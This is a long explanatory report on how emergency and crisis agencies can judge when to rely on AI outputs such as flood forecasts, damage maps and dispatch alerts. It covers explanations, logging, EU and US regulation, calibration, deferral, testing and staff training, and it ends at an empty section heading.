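*A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes another model, which the Texas A&M team used to assess roads during the two hurricanes. Crews with little time are likely to inspect the roads that such a model marks as damaged and skip those it marks as clear. That would be sensible, but any damage the model missed would probably go unchecked, which Mosier and Skitka would call an error of omission.

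Checking only the flagged stretches would also distort any record the agency keeps. Suppose 30 of 200 stretches of road are blocked. The model flags 25 stretches, of which 20 are blocked, and marks the other 175 as clear. Crews who visit only the flagged stretches find that the model was right 80% of the time. Their visits can't show them that it missed 10 blocked stretches, and they may not learn of one until an ambulance reaches it. If they also checked 20 of the "clear" stretches at random, they would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one that was blocked.

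Between disasters, damage assessors have time to build a better record of a model's accuracy by comparing its old maps with the reports of engineers who visited the buildings. They would also need reports on buildings the model marked as undamaged, and separate results for sharp and blurred images. The record still might not apply to the next disaster. A model that was accurate on hurricanes may not recognise earthquake damage, and no one can check this in the first hours after an earthquake.

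A track record also applies to a particular version of a model. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told KJZZ that developers can update AI weather models within months or even weeks, while traditional ones take a year or more. A record from 2025 is only indirect evidence about a version released in 2026. Forecasters can test a new version on past storms, as they did before the 2025 season, provided those storms were not in its training data. A damage team could do the same with old drone images, but only if the vendor announces the update.

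Forecasters can largely rely on a verified record of storm tracks instead of understanding the model, because outcomes arrive quickly, nobody selects which ones to observe, and several physics-based models are available for comparison. Damage assessors can rely on a record in this way only after someone has checked the map's inputs and a sample of its results. The vulnerability rankings of Burkina Faso's communes will never have such a record. Counting deaths after the next flood would not show which ranking was better, because aid sent to the top-ranked communes may have prevented deaths there.

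## Which explanations do auditors, courts and affected people need?

Away from the duty desk, a developer may also need an explanation to find a fault in a model, a reviewer to reconstruct a decision after an emergency, and a resident to contest that decision. These people usually have days or weeks to study it, rather than seconds.

### Finding faults in a model

Explanation methods have clearly helped developers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that scored well at recognising horses. Heat maps showed that it was often responding to a line of text in the corner that named the picture's source, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The model stopped recognising the horse when the researchers removed this text, and labelled a car a horse when they pasted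 the text onto a picture of one. The test photographs carried the same text, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the fault.

Something similar happened during the pandemic with models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that these models lost much of their accuracy when tested on images from new hospitals. Heat maps suggested why, since they often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs.

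In the horse example, the heat map gave the researchers a suspicion, which they confirmed by editing pictures and running the model again. A developer of damage-mapping software could test in the same way whether the model relies on the blue tarpaulins that people spread over broken roofs. A model that does will miss damaged houses on the first day, before anyone has handed out tarpaulins.

This method works less well when the developer doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on wrong cues. The explanation methods they tested were poor at revealing a cue that the tester did not already suspect, especially one with no visible outline, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to a wrong cue that the model was not using. A heat map might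 well miss a similar fault in a damage model, such as reacting to the sharpness of a drone image. Developers therefore need to test models on images from new places and cameras as well.

### Reconstructing a decision

After an emergency, many agencies hold an after-action review to establish what happened, what people knew at the time and what should change. Auditors and courts ask similar questions. Suppose the levee in the earlier example failed at 05:00 and the mayor had not ordered an evacuation. A chart of feature attributions would show which inputs received credit for the 35% forecast, but the reviewer would need a decision log to learn who knew that the upstream gauge had failed and what the mayor heard.

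| What the log contains | What the reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| The forecast as it appeared on screen, with the time | Whether the warning came early enough to act on |
| The model version and its settings | Which model to run again |
| The input values, including the missing gauge | Whether a faulty input changed the forecast |
| The messages sent to the operations centre and the mayor | Where the caveats dropped out |
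| The decision, who made it and a one-sentence reason | What the mayor knew and considered |

With the model version and the inputs, the reviewer can repeat the forecast. If engineers later recover the failed gauge's stored readings, the reviewer can rerun the forecast with them to see whether the failure mattered, for example whether the forecast rises from 35% to 60%. If the vendor has retrained the model and kept no copy, neither a new run nor a new attribution will describe the model the analyst used. A chatbot's log has to include the prompt, the documents and the answer, because the same prompt may produce a different answer next time.

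A log also helps reviewers allow for hindsight. Once they know that the levee failed, a 35% chance can seem more alarming than it did at 01:40. A note of the mayor's reason written at 02:10 is better evidence than a reason the mayor composes for an inquiry, because people, like language models, can produce plausible reasons after the fact.

### Contesting a decision

If a town refuses a family emergency housing support because software rated the damage to their home as minor, the family needs to know what decided the case and how to show that it was wrong. A plain notice could state that the support requires major damage, that software rated the house from an aerial picture taken on 3 October, that nobody visited, and that the family can send photographs. If the notice included the picture with the building's outline drawn on it, the family might see that the software had assessed half of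 their lawn, whereas a list of how much each pixel contributed to the rating would be of little use to them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in February 2025, in a case about automated credit checks. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month. The court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A court could also have checked this kind of counterfactual explanation more easily than a set of credits.

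The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern those made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions that officials make using certain AI outputs. *Article 86* entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the overlap with other EU law makes the right's added value questionable, but that the right can still be useful.

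The town could arguably comply by telling the family that software had rated the damage as minor and that minor damage does not qualify. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a higher standard, under which explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. To do that, the family would also need the picture.

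### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, such as dispatch centres, which use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It rewrote the article on AI literacy and postponed most high-risk duties, but did not change the wording on transparency, human oversight and explanation. The table gives the dates for the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

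| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system support their staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, in its present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 12, records | High-risk systems log events automatically | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, transparency | Providers design systems whose output deployers can interpret, and supply instructions | From 2 December 2027 |
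| Article 14, human oversight | Providers design systems that people can oversee effectively | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, explanation | Deployers explain decisions to the people affected | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty is weaker, but it covers every AI system, including chatbots and damage maps.

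Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances that could make it dangerous. They must describe features that help to explain the system's output only "where applicable", so the article does not oblige a vendor to supply SHAP credits or heat maps. A dispatcher may find the error rates and limitations more useful than either.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. A disaster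 inquiry may start later than that, so an agency would need to keep the logs of a serious incident for longer.

The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained August 2026. But Article 86 concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and most of the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether the family could use the right before then.

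### Which crisis tools count as high-risk

*How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), highlights the Annex III entry on emergency calls. This entry covers systems that evaluate and classify these calls, dispatch emergency services, set priorities for dispatch or triage emergency patients. Another entry covers systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and the family's housing support is probably one of those benefits.

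In examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a tool that listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, but one that only transcribes the call is not. The Copenhagen system would presumably be high-risk. Wildfire software is high-risk if it recommends where to send crews, but not if it only gives a general forecast of how fires might spread. Software that advises on positioning crews before a probable emergency can qualify for an exemption if human analysts and the commander confirm its assessment.

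So the same flood model could be high-risk in one product and not in another, depending on whether the product turns the forecast into a dispatch recommendation. Most cyclone forecasts and chatbot summaries probably fall outside the list. The boundaries may still change, because the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission intended to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

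Some dispatch centres will have longer to comply. If a vendor first sells a system before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, public authorities and their vendors have until 2 August 2030 to meet the requirements. The omnibus applies this rule to each type and model of system, so a centre that buys another copy in 2028 gets the same extra time.

A tool outside the high-risk list may still have to meet other transparency rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires that users know when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 50 also requires authorities to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A flood alert that an emergency manager has checked and issued would therefore normally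 need no label.

### US federal rules

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions in infrastructure such as emergency services is presumed to be high-impact.

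Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, arrange human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to do so or stop using the system. If an agency has no access to the model or its data, it can test the system by submitting queries and observing the outputs. An agency can therefore meet the minimum practices even if the system is a black box to it, and the practices do not include explaining individual outputs.

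An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in the memorandum if it would unacceptably impede critical operations, and an agency might well argue during a disaster that it does. The memorandum binds federal agencies such as FEMA, which coordinates the national disaster response, but not the counties and cities where most emergency managers work.

### Can someone oversee advice they cannot understand?

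Article 14 does not require an overseer to follow the model's calculation. A dispatcher in Copenhagen who knew that most alerts were false and that the model ignored gasping could ask the caller again about breathing and overrule the alert. This would meet much of the duty without any explanation of the alert. In the levee example, an analyst who knew that nobody had tested the model with the river that high could distrust the 35% forecast but could not correct it, because the analyst would have no way of telling whether it was too high or too low.

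*EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide to the Act, suggests that vendors should test their explanations with the people who will oversee the system. A reviewer might check for this testing when judging whether those people can interpret the system's output.

Critics argue that requiring human oversight mostly shifts blame. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask. An agency can then justify using a faulty system because a person supervises it, and hold that person responsible when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people who are blamed for a system they had little control over to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

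There is good evidence that people often oversee single outputs badly. On average, the Swedish dispatchers lost accuracy by departing from the AI's output, as did the hurricane forecasters at long range. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter objects that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". Whether human oversight also shifts blame depends on what inquiries and courts do, which these studies did not examine.

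Green proposes moving much of the responsibility from the individual to the institution. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes the proposal as requiring an agency to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system and then submit it to democratic review. This seems well suited to crisis work, because an agency can spend months examining a dispatch system before it is used, while a dispatcher has only seconds to judge an alert.

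Defenders of human oversight reply that it can work if the agency has tested the system, set rules for overriding it and kept logs. The damage assessment at Dekle Beach supports them. The researchers were able to withhold the results from coarse images, without needing an explanation of any label, because they knew the model's limits and had the authority to do so. An operations centre could turn such knowledge into a rule that a duty officer can follow without understanding the model. For example, if the upstream gauge fails, staff must send someone to the levee whatever the forecast.

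What a log records can affect whether the overseer is blamed. If it shows only that an officer clicked "confirm" at 02:08, the officer is easy to blame. If it also shows that 60 alerts arrived that hour and that the vendor had never tested the model at that river level, the officer looks less responsible. Rules about giving reasons can also push dispatchers to follow alerts they think are wrong. If they have to justify ignoring an alert but not following one, following it is safer for them. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both kinds of decision would remove some of that pressure.

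Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes a municipal pilot that combined several of these measures. The system, Climate RADAR, uses language models to recommend actions during floods and heatwaves. It passes uncertain recommendations to a person, and an operator must approve any citywide siren or shelter opening. Municipal staff had asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong, so the pilot logged every recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. Staff then gave the system an average trust rating of 4.4 out of 5.

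Lim credits the log with raising trust, but the pilot did not compare the same system with and without a log, so the rating cannot show this. The paper's main results give almost the same figure, 4.41, for the whole system in a user study of 52 participants, compared with 3.38 for conventional dashboards. Climate RADAR also differed from the dashboards in its recommendations, safeguards and display of uncertainty, any of which could have raised trust. A high rating also does not show that staff rejected more wrong recommendations, since people can trust a log without reading it. A better test would record how often staff used the log to find a wrong recommendation and whether anyone then corrected the system.

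## What can tell a practitioner when to rely on an AI output, if not an explanation?

SAPEA argues that practitioners become overconfident in AI because they don't know whether a model suits the task, how uncertain its output is, or how to adapt or reverse the action it suggests. It argues that a shortage of explanations is not the cause. Its review recommends giving response teams uncertainty ranges, notes on when not to use a tool, and a clear way to overrule it.

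SAPEA cites no experiment for this claim, but it fits the finding that explanations often make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. An opinion article in the Earth-science magazine Eos (2024) asks developers for similar documentation but still recommends interpretable models or, for more complex tasks, explanation methods. Both may be right, because an explanation can expose a broken sensor, and an error rate shows how often the model is wrong.

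### Probabilities and the cost of precautions

A calibrated probability can guide a decision without any explanation. Suppose that moving equipment out of a riverside depot costs 1,000 euros and prevents a loss of 5,000 euros if the river floods. As with the evacuation of the valley, acting is cheaper on average when the probability exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it averts

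Here the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20%. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of flooding on each of 100 nights. If the forecasts are calibrated, the river floods on about 30 of them, and the depot manager saves money overall by moving the equipment on all 100. The manager doesn't need to know why the model gave 30%. But if the agency uses the same model in a new region where floods occur on only 10% of such nights, moving the equipment each time loses money.

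| 100 nights with a 30% forecast | Original region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a flood | 30 | 10 |
| Cost of moving the equipment every night | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Losses if the equipment stays | €150,000 | €50,000 |
| Effect of following the rule | Saves €50,000 | Wastes €50,000 |
| Unnecessary moves | 70 | 90 |

The manager can't see the difference because the screen shows 30% in both regions. Nor can the manager infer it from frequent false alarms, since 70 of the 100 moves are unnecessary even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. After nine wasted moves out of ten, staff may stop responding to the forecasts, even when the river does flood.

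An agency can detect the problem by counting how often floods follow its 30% forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, there is about a 4% chance that 20 nights with a 30% forecast will bring two floods or fewer. If the true rate is 10%, that chance is about 68%. The agency would then detect the fault more often than not after 20 such nights, and could read "30%" as 10% and leave the equipment in place. But several nights in the same storm are not separate tests, so a county with few storms could wait years for enough cases.

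To be useful, a calibrated model also has to give higher probabilities on the nights that turn out to be dangerous. If the river floods on 10% of all nights in the wet season, a model that forecasts a 10% chance of flooding every night is perfectly calibrated, but the manager following it would never move anything.

A more basic objection is that many losses in a crisis, such as deaths or a loss of public trust, have no agreed monetary value. A rough range can still reduce the disagreement. If officials agree that the loss averted is between 4 and 10 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold for acting is between 10% and 25%. They can then act on any forecast above 25%, hold back below 10%, and discuss only the forecasts in between.

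### Do people read uncertainty correctly?

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 staff at a German hospital forecasts of care demand and staff absences. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who regularly plan shifts. One version of the display had a shaded band showing the range of likely values and a button that opened an explanation of how to read the band.

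Participants often misread the band. Their average F1 score was 0.38 for identifying the days with the least uncertain demand forecasts and 0.31 for identifying the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts. The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, but many of these participants had misunderstood the band that lowered it.

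A further version added a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants found 75% of the most uncertain days, up from 44%, but did no better at finding the least uncertain ones. They always used this version after the one with only the band, so practice may explain the gain.

The same participants had almost no trouble naming the days that needed a staffing change, which the screen marked for them (F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.96). A flood display could mark the nights above an agreed threshold, so staff would not have to interpret the 30% themselves. The mark would still be wrong whenever the probability was wrong, and whoever set the threshold would in effect be deciding for everyone else.

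Probabilities are not always better than explanations. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, students answering law school logic questions scored 47.0% when they saw the model's probability for each option, about the same as when they saw only its answer. Students who saw its answer and a written explanation scored 72.5%. On the visual puzzles, the probability format had the highest score (60.5%), but the differences between formats could have been due to chance. The researchers had deliberately included many questions that the model got wrong, which may have made its probabilities less reliable than usual.

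### A one-page scope note for a damage map

Developers often describe a model's methods and limitations in a short document called a model card. SAPEA recommends a version for crisis work that states the conditions in which a tool is fit for use and the assumptions behind it. A card for an imaginary damage-mapping tool might look like this.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use it for | Choosing which streets engineers visit first |
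| Do not use it for | Declaring a building safe, or refusing anyone aid |
| Tested on | 4,000 houses after three American hurricanes, with engineers' reports for 600 of them |
| Results | Of every 100 houses marked "destroyed", about 70 were. Of every 100 destroyed houses, the tool marked about 80 |
| Not tested on | Earthquakes, concrete apartment blocks, snow |
| Do not use it when | A pixel covers more than 5 cm of ground, or the building outlines miss the roofs |
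| Local check | 50 houses marked "destroyed" in this county, visited in May: 36 were destroyed |
| Who can withdraw the map | The duty engineer, without asking the vendor |
| Version | 3.2. This page expires when the vendor updates the model |

An emergency manager can act on every line of this page without knowing how a neural network works. The results need both percentages because a success count alone can mislead. Eos reports that a Californian system that looks for smoke in camera footage identified 77 fires in its first two months before anyone had called the emergency number about them. That is impressive, but a fire chief would also want to know how many fires the system missed and how many false alerts it raised.

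The page should cover the whole system, including how its warnings are delivered. After the 2023 earthquakes on the border of Turkey and Syria, people reported that alerts from Google's Android system, which detects shaking through mobile phones, had reached users inconsistently. According to Eos, Google's lack of openness left it unclear whether the system had failed and, if so, whether the problem was in the model's training, the detection of the earthquake or the triggering of the alert.

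The local check guards against domain shift, and it can be small. Suppose the vendor's figure is 70%, but only 25 of 50 local houses marked "destroyed" really are. The true local rate is probably between about 37% and 63%, so the vendor's figure does not hold in this county. If the agency had visited only ten houses and found five destroyed, the range would be about 24% to 76%, and the vendor could still be right. As with the blocked roads, the agency also needs to visit some places the tool marked undamaged.

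Scope notes have two weaknesses. First, a severe disaster is likely to fall outside the tested conditions, so a strict note would rule out the tool when people most want it. A more practical note would allow limited use in that case, such as choosing where to send the first drone, but not deciding how many tents to order. Second, a duty officer who receives a map at 02:00 may never open the note. SAPEA does not cite a test of whether crisis teams heed such notes. Printing the most important warning on the map itself would help, and software could be designed not to label images that are too coarse.

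### Asking people to decide first

A scope note describes a tool in general, but an officer still has to judge each output. Some designers try to make people think harder at that moment with "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance of advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a required alternative hypothesis serve the same purpose.

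Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with two that showed the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the first of the three designs, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

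| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, forcing also makes people follow correct advice less often. Judging by the figures in the table, the share of right answers when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

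Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. At those rates, it raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right, so the gains and losses cancel out if the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. These estimates are rough because people might behave differently with a better AI. An agency could still accept lower accuracy if following wrong advice did far more harm than rejecting right advice.

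The designs also slow users down and reduce their goodwill. A 30-second wait on each alert would take up half of every hour for an officer who gets 60 alerts an hour, and it would be unacceptable during a cardiac arrest. In a study by Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues using timed puzzles, answering before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance but added 14 seconds per puzzle.

Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than those that showed the advice at once (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). With the forcing designs, they also reported slightly less trust in the system and less willingness to use it, but these differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. An agency that chose software by asking staff which version they preferred could therefore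 pick the one that leads to the most over-reliance.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, participants with a high need for cognition chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute more often with forcing (11% against 2%). Those with a low need for cognition did not improve significantly (6% against 3%). But both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient, which makes the difference between them less clear. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats need for cognition as one reason to adapt the type of support to the person.

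Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Forcing therefore seems best suited to infrequent decisions with some time to spare. In the levee example, staff at the operations centre could write down their own estimate of the danger before opening the forecast.

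### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

A system can answer only when its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person, which avoids slowing people down on every case. Researchers call this deferral, or selective prediction. Cohen and colleagues calculated how well a related rule would have worked on their visual puzzles. The rule used the model's answer when its highest probability was well above the second highest, and the student's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the same students when they saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation reuses those students' answers, so the rule still needs a test with new people.

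Such calculations usually assume that people handle a deferred case as they would without AI, but experiments contradict this. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used data from wildlife conservation, found that people's accuracy depended on what they were told about the AI's prediction and its decision to defer.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 259 clinicians in nine American states who decided on treatment for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, the clinicians' decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. When the system instead displayed a message that it deferred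 to them, they regained part of the lost accuracy.

But the clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed than they did with no AI. They did this even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI at work. A damage assessor might similarly treat a building that the software left blank as undamaged. A label such as "not assessed, send someone" would be harder to misread, but it would also need testing.

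The experiment also tested deferral under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system can use only its own confidence to decide when to defer. If it is overconfident under domain shift, it will fail to defer in the cases where a person is most needed.

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), three deferral methods passed about 10% of a set of chest X-rays to a person, but 38–48% of the X-rays with the rarer diagnosis. The researchers then asked 226 online participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When 90% of the pictures were smooth, participants classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when the two types were equally common.

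Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to wrongly switch to the other answer. If a damage model was trained mainly on intact houses, most of the houses it defers might be destroyed ones, and an assessor who had just marked fifteen in a row as destroyed might doubt that the sixteenth was too. The researchers suggest warning users that deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. Trained assessors may be less easily misled than the participants, who had seen only a few example galaxies and received no feedback.

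Workload also limits how many cases a tool can defer to people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. It proposes a deferral method that accounts for how many cases the person has already handled. In a city with 20,000 damaged buildings, a tool that defers 10% of them leaves 2,000 for people to judge, or about 33 hours of work at a minute each. If unfamiliar conditions raise the share to 40%, the work grows to about 133 hours, when staff have the least time for it.

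### Showing where two models disagree

A display can also flag cases where a second model disagrees with the first. Suppose each model correctly labels 80% of buildings as damaged or undamaged, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they agree on 68% of the buildings. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). When they disagree, one must be wrong, so an assessor has good reason to look at the photograph.

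Models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time, so their agreement doesn't help a practitioner tell whether an output is right. Hurricane forecasters' practice of comparing AI with physics-based models works better because the two types tend to make different errors.

Even with independent models, the assessor would have to check 32% of the buildings, and might not respond to the flag. Participants in the used-car experiment did not change how they used the AI's advice when its two partial assessments conflicted. A flag may therefore work better with an instruction, such as "models disagree, check the photograph".

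### Who does the testing?

All of these aids require someone to have measured the model's performance, which is hard for an agency with one employee or none. Greenberg and Anderson report that smaller jurisdictions also lack IT staff to advise them on AI, and that several universities have found it hard to run tests with agencies, partly because most agencies are so small.

Vendors have the staff and data to test their products, but they also have an interest in a good result. Greenberg and Anderson list questions that an agency can ask vendors without technical knowledge. Has the product performed well in real use, or only in simulations? Is the vendor open about the product's shortcomings? Can the agency try the product before full implementation? A vendor can give reassuring answers to all of these, so it is worth asking for the name of another agency that has used the product and calling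 that agency.

The agency can also do some testing itself. In shadow testing, which Greenberg and Anderson mention as a low-risk way to try new tools, the system runs alongside normal work but nobody acts on its output. For the flood model, someone would record each evening's forecast and whether the river flooded. Staff can do this in a spreadsheet without a data scientist, as long as they keep the record consistently.

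A single agency will often collect too few cases. A county that gets two forecasts a year of around 30% needs ten years to collect 20 of them, but twenty similar counties pooling their records could do it in six months. They would all have to use the same version of the model, and the cases would have to come from different storms. Pooling can also hide local faults. If the model's probabilities are too high in half the counties and too low in the other half, the combined figures may look well calibrated.

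Several organisations have proposed shared evaluation. The American initiative behind the Aspen Digital workshops announced in August 2026 that it would publish a playbook for testing AI tools and assess promising ones in pilot jurisdictions, so other communities could copy what worked. It also plans a lasting network of agencies and partners. The Eos article calls for regular independent evaluations with public results, supported by bodies such as the US Government Accountability Office.

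For Europe, SAPEA suggests common benchmarks and a platform on which agencies share what works and what fails. SAPEA would begin with early warning and damage assessment, where the technology is most mature, and compare AI tools with physics-based models and human experts. Flood forecasts and chatbots need different tests, so someone would have to keep a catalogue of benchmarks up to date. A benchmark also loses its value if its test cases end up in the models' training data.

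SAPEA's more demanding option is to require certification, with independent audits, before civil protection services may use a tool. The EU's Emergency Response Coordination Centre or national authorities could run the scheme. A one-person agency would then not have to judge a vendor's claims alone, but the scheme needs trained auditors and could delay useful tools. A certificate would also only describe how a tool performed under the conditions of the audit. An auditor can measure how often a damage model is wrong on sharp images of hurricane damage, but it may take someone in the county to notice that the model's building outlines are ten years old.

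## What training do crisis workers get, and does it improve their reliance on AI?

Emergency managers are more likely to notice that a damage model is using old building outlines if someone has taught them to check for this. Practitioners ask for training, and EU law now requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, but courses with similar titles can teach very different things.

A course on damage maps might explain how the model learned from thousands of labelled pictures, show participants how to load drone photographs and print a map, or give them a map made from blurred photographs to see whether they refuse to use it. Only the last exercise gives participants direct practice in calibrated reliance, though knowing how the model works or how to run it may help.

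### Courses on how AI works and how to use it

Louisiana's emergency management office (GOHSEP) held an eight-hour course over two days in August 2025. According to GOHSEP's *Leveraging AI for Emergency Management* (2025), it covered the fundamentals of AI, common model types, uses in administration and communication, ethics, and ways to fit AI into existing systems. Coursera's *AI and Disaster Management*, a general online course in three modules, goes further into the technology, including topics such as neural networks and text mining. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran a free online course on machine learning in 2023 for people who work with weather models.

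Other courses mainly teach people to operate chatbots. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Emergency Management Practices* is a two-day course for beginners, linked to Oklahoma's 2026 emergency management conference. Participants practise with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, using plans, grant applications or reports they are already working on. This helps because the person who wrote an evacuation plan is well placed to see what a chatbot has left out. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Emergency Managers* is a one-day version. Both courses are advertised as covering "responsible" use, but neither description mentions practice in finding errors.

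Commercial providers sell similar training. Public Sector Network's *AI in Emergency Management* teaches incident controllers, duty officers and analysts to identify "high-value, low-risk" uses of AI and to apply it to situational awareness. Tonex's *AI for Crisis Mapping and Disaster Recovery Training*, a self-paced online course, covers assessing damage and coordinating humanitarian response. The US government lists the Tonex course in a training catalogue, but this isn't evidence that the course works.

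The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lists about 130 free online courses for emergency workers and the public in its *Independent Study Program Course Brochure* (2026). None is about AI, though one explains how to read a flood insurance map and others cover social media and digital mapping. FEMA also offers classroom courses, which the brochure does not list.

Federal training has also been interrupted. Early in 2026, FEMA suspended the work of its National Training and Education Division, except for activities supporting the football World Cup (FEMA, 2026). *Apply Today* (FEMA, 2026) shows that FEMA's university was accepting registrations for courses in the third quarter. An agency that relied on one annual federal course could have missed a year of training.

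France's national school for fire officers, ENSOSP, trains 31,000 professional and volunteer officers. UCP Knowledge Network's *ENSOSP* describes how the school is exploring AI for learning, planning and decision-making. Some of its online courses already use AI to adapt to the learner's level, and it plans to combine AI with virtual reality to make scenarios more realistic. Both use AI to deliver training, but the article doesn't describe any lessons in judging an AI system's output, such as when to doubt a fire forecast.

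### Courses on when to doubt a tool

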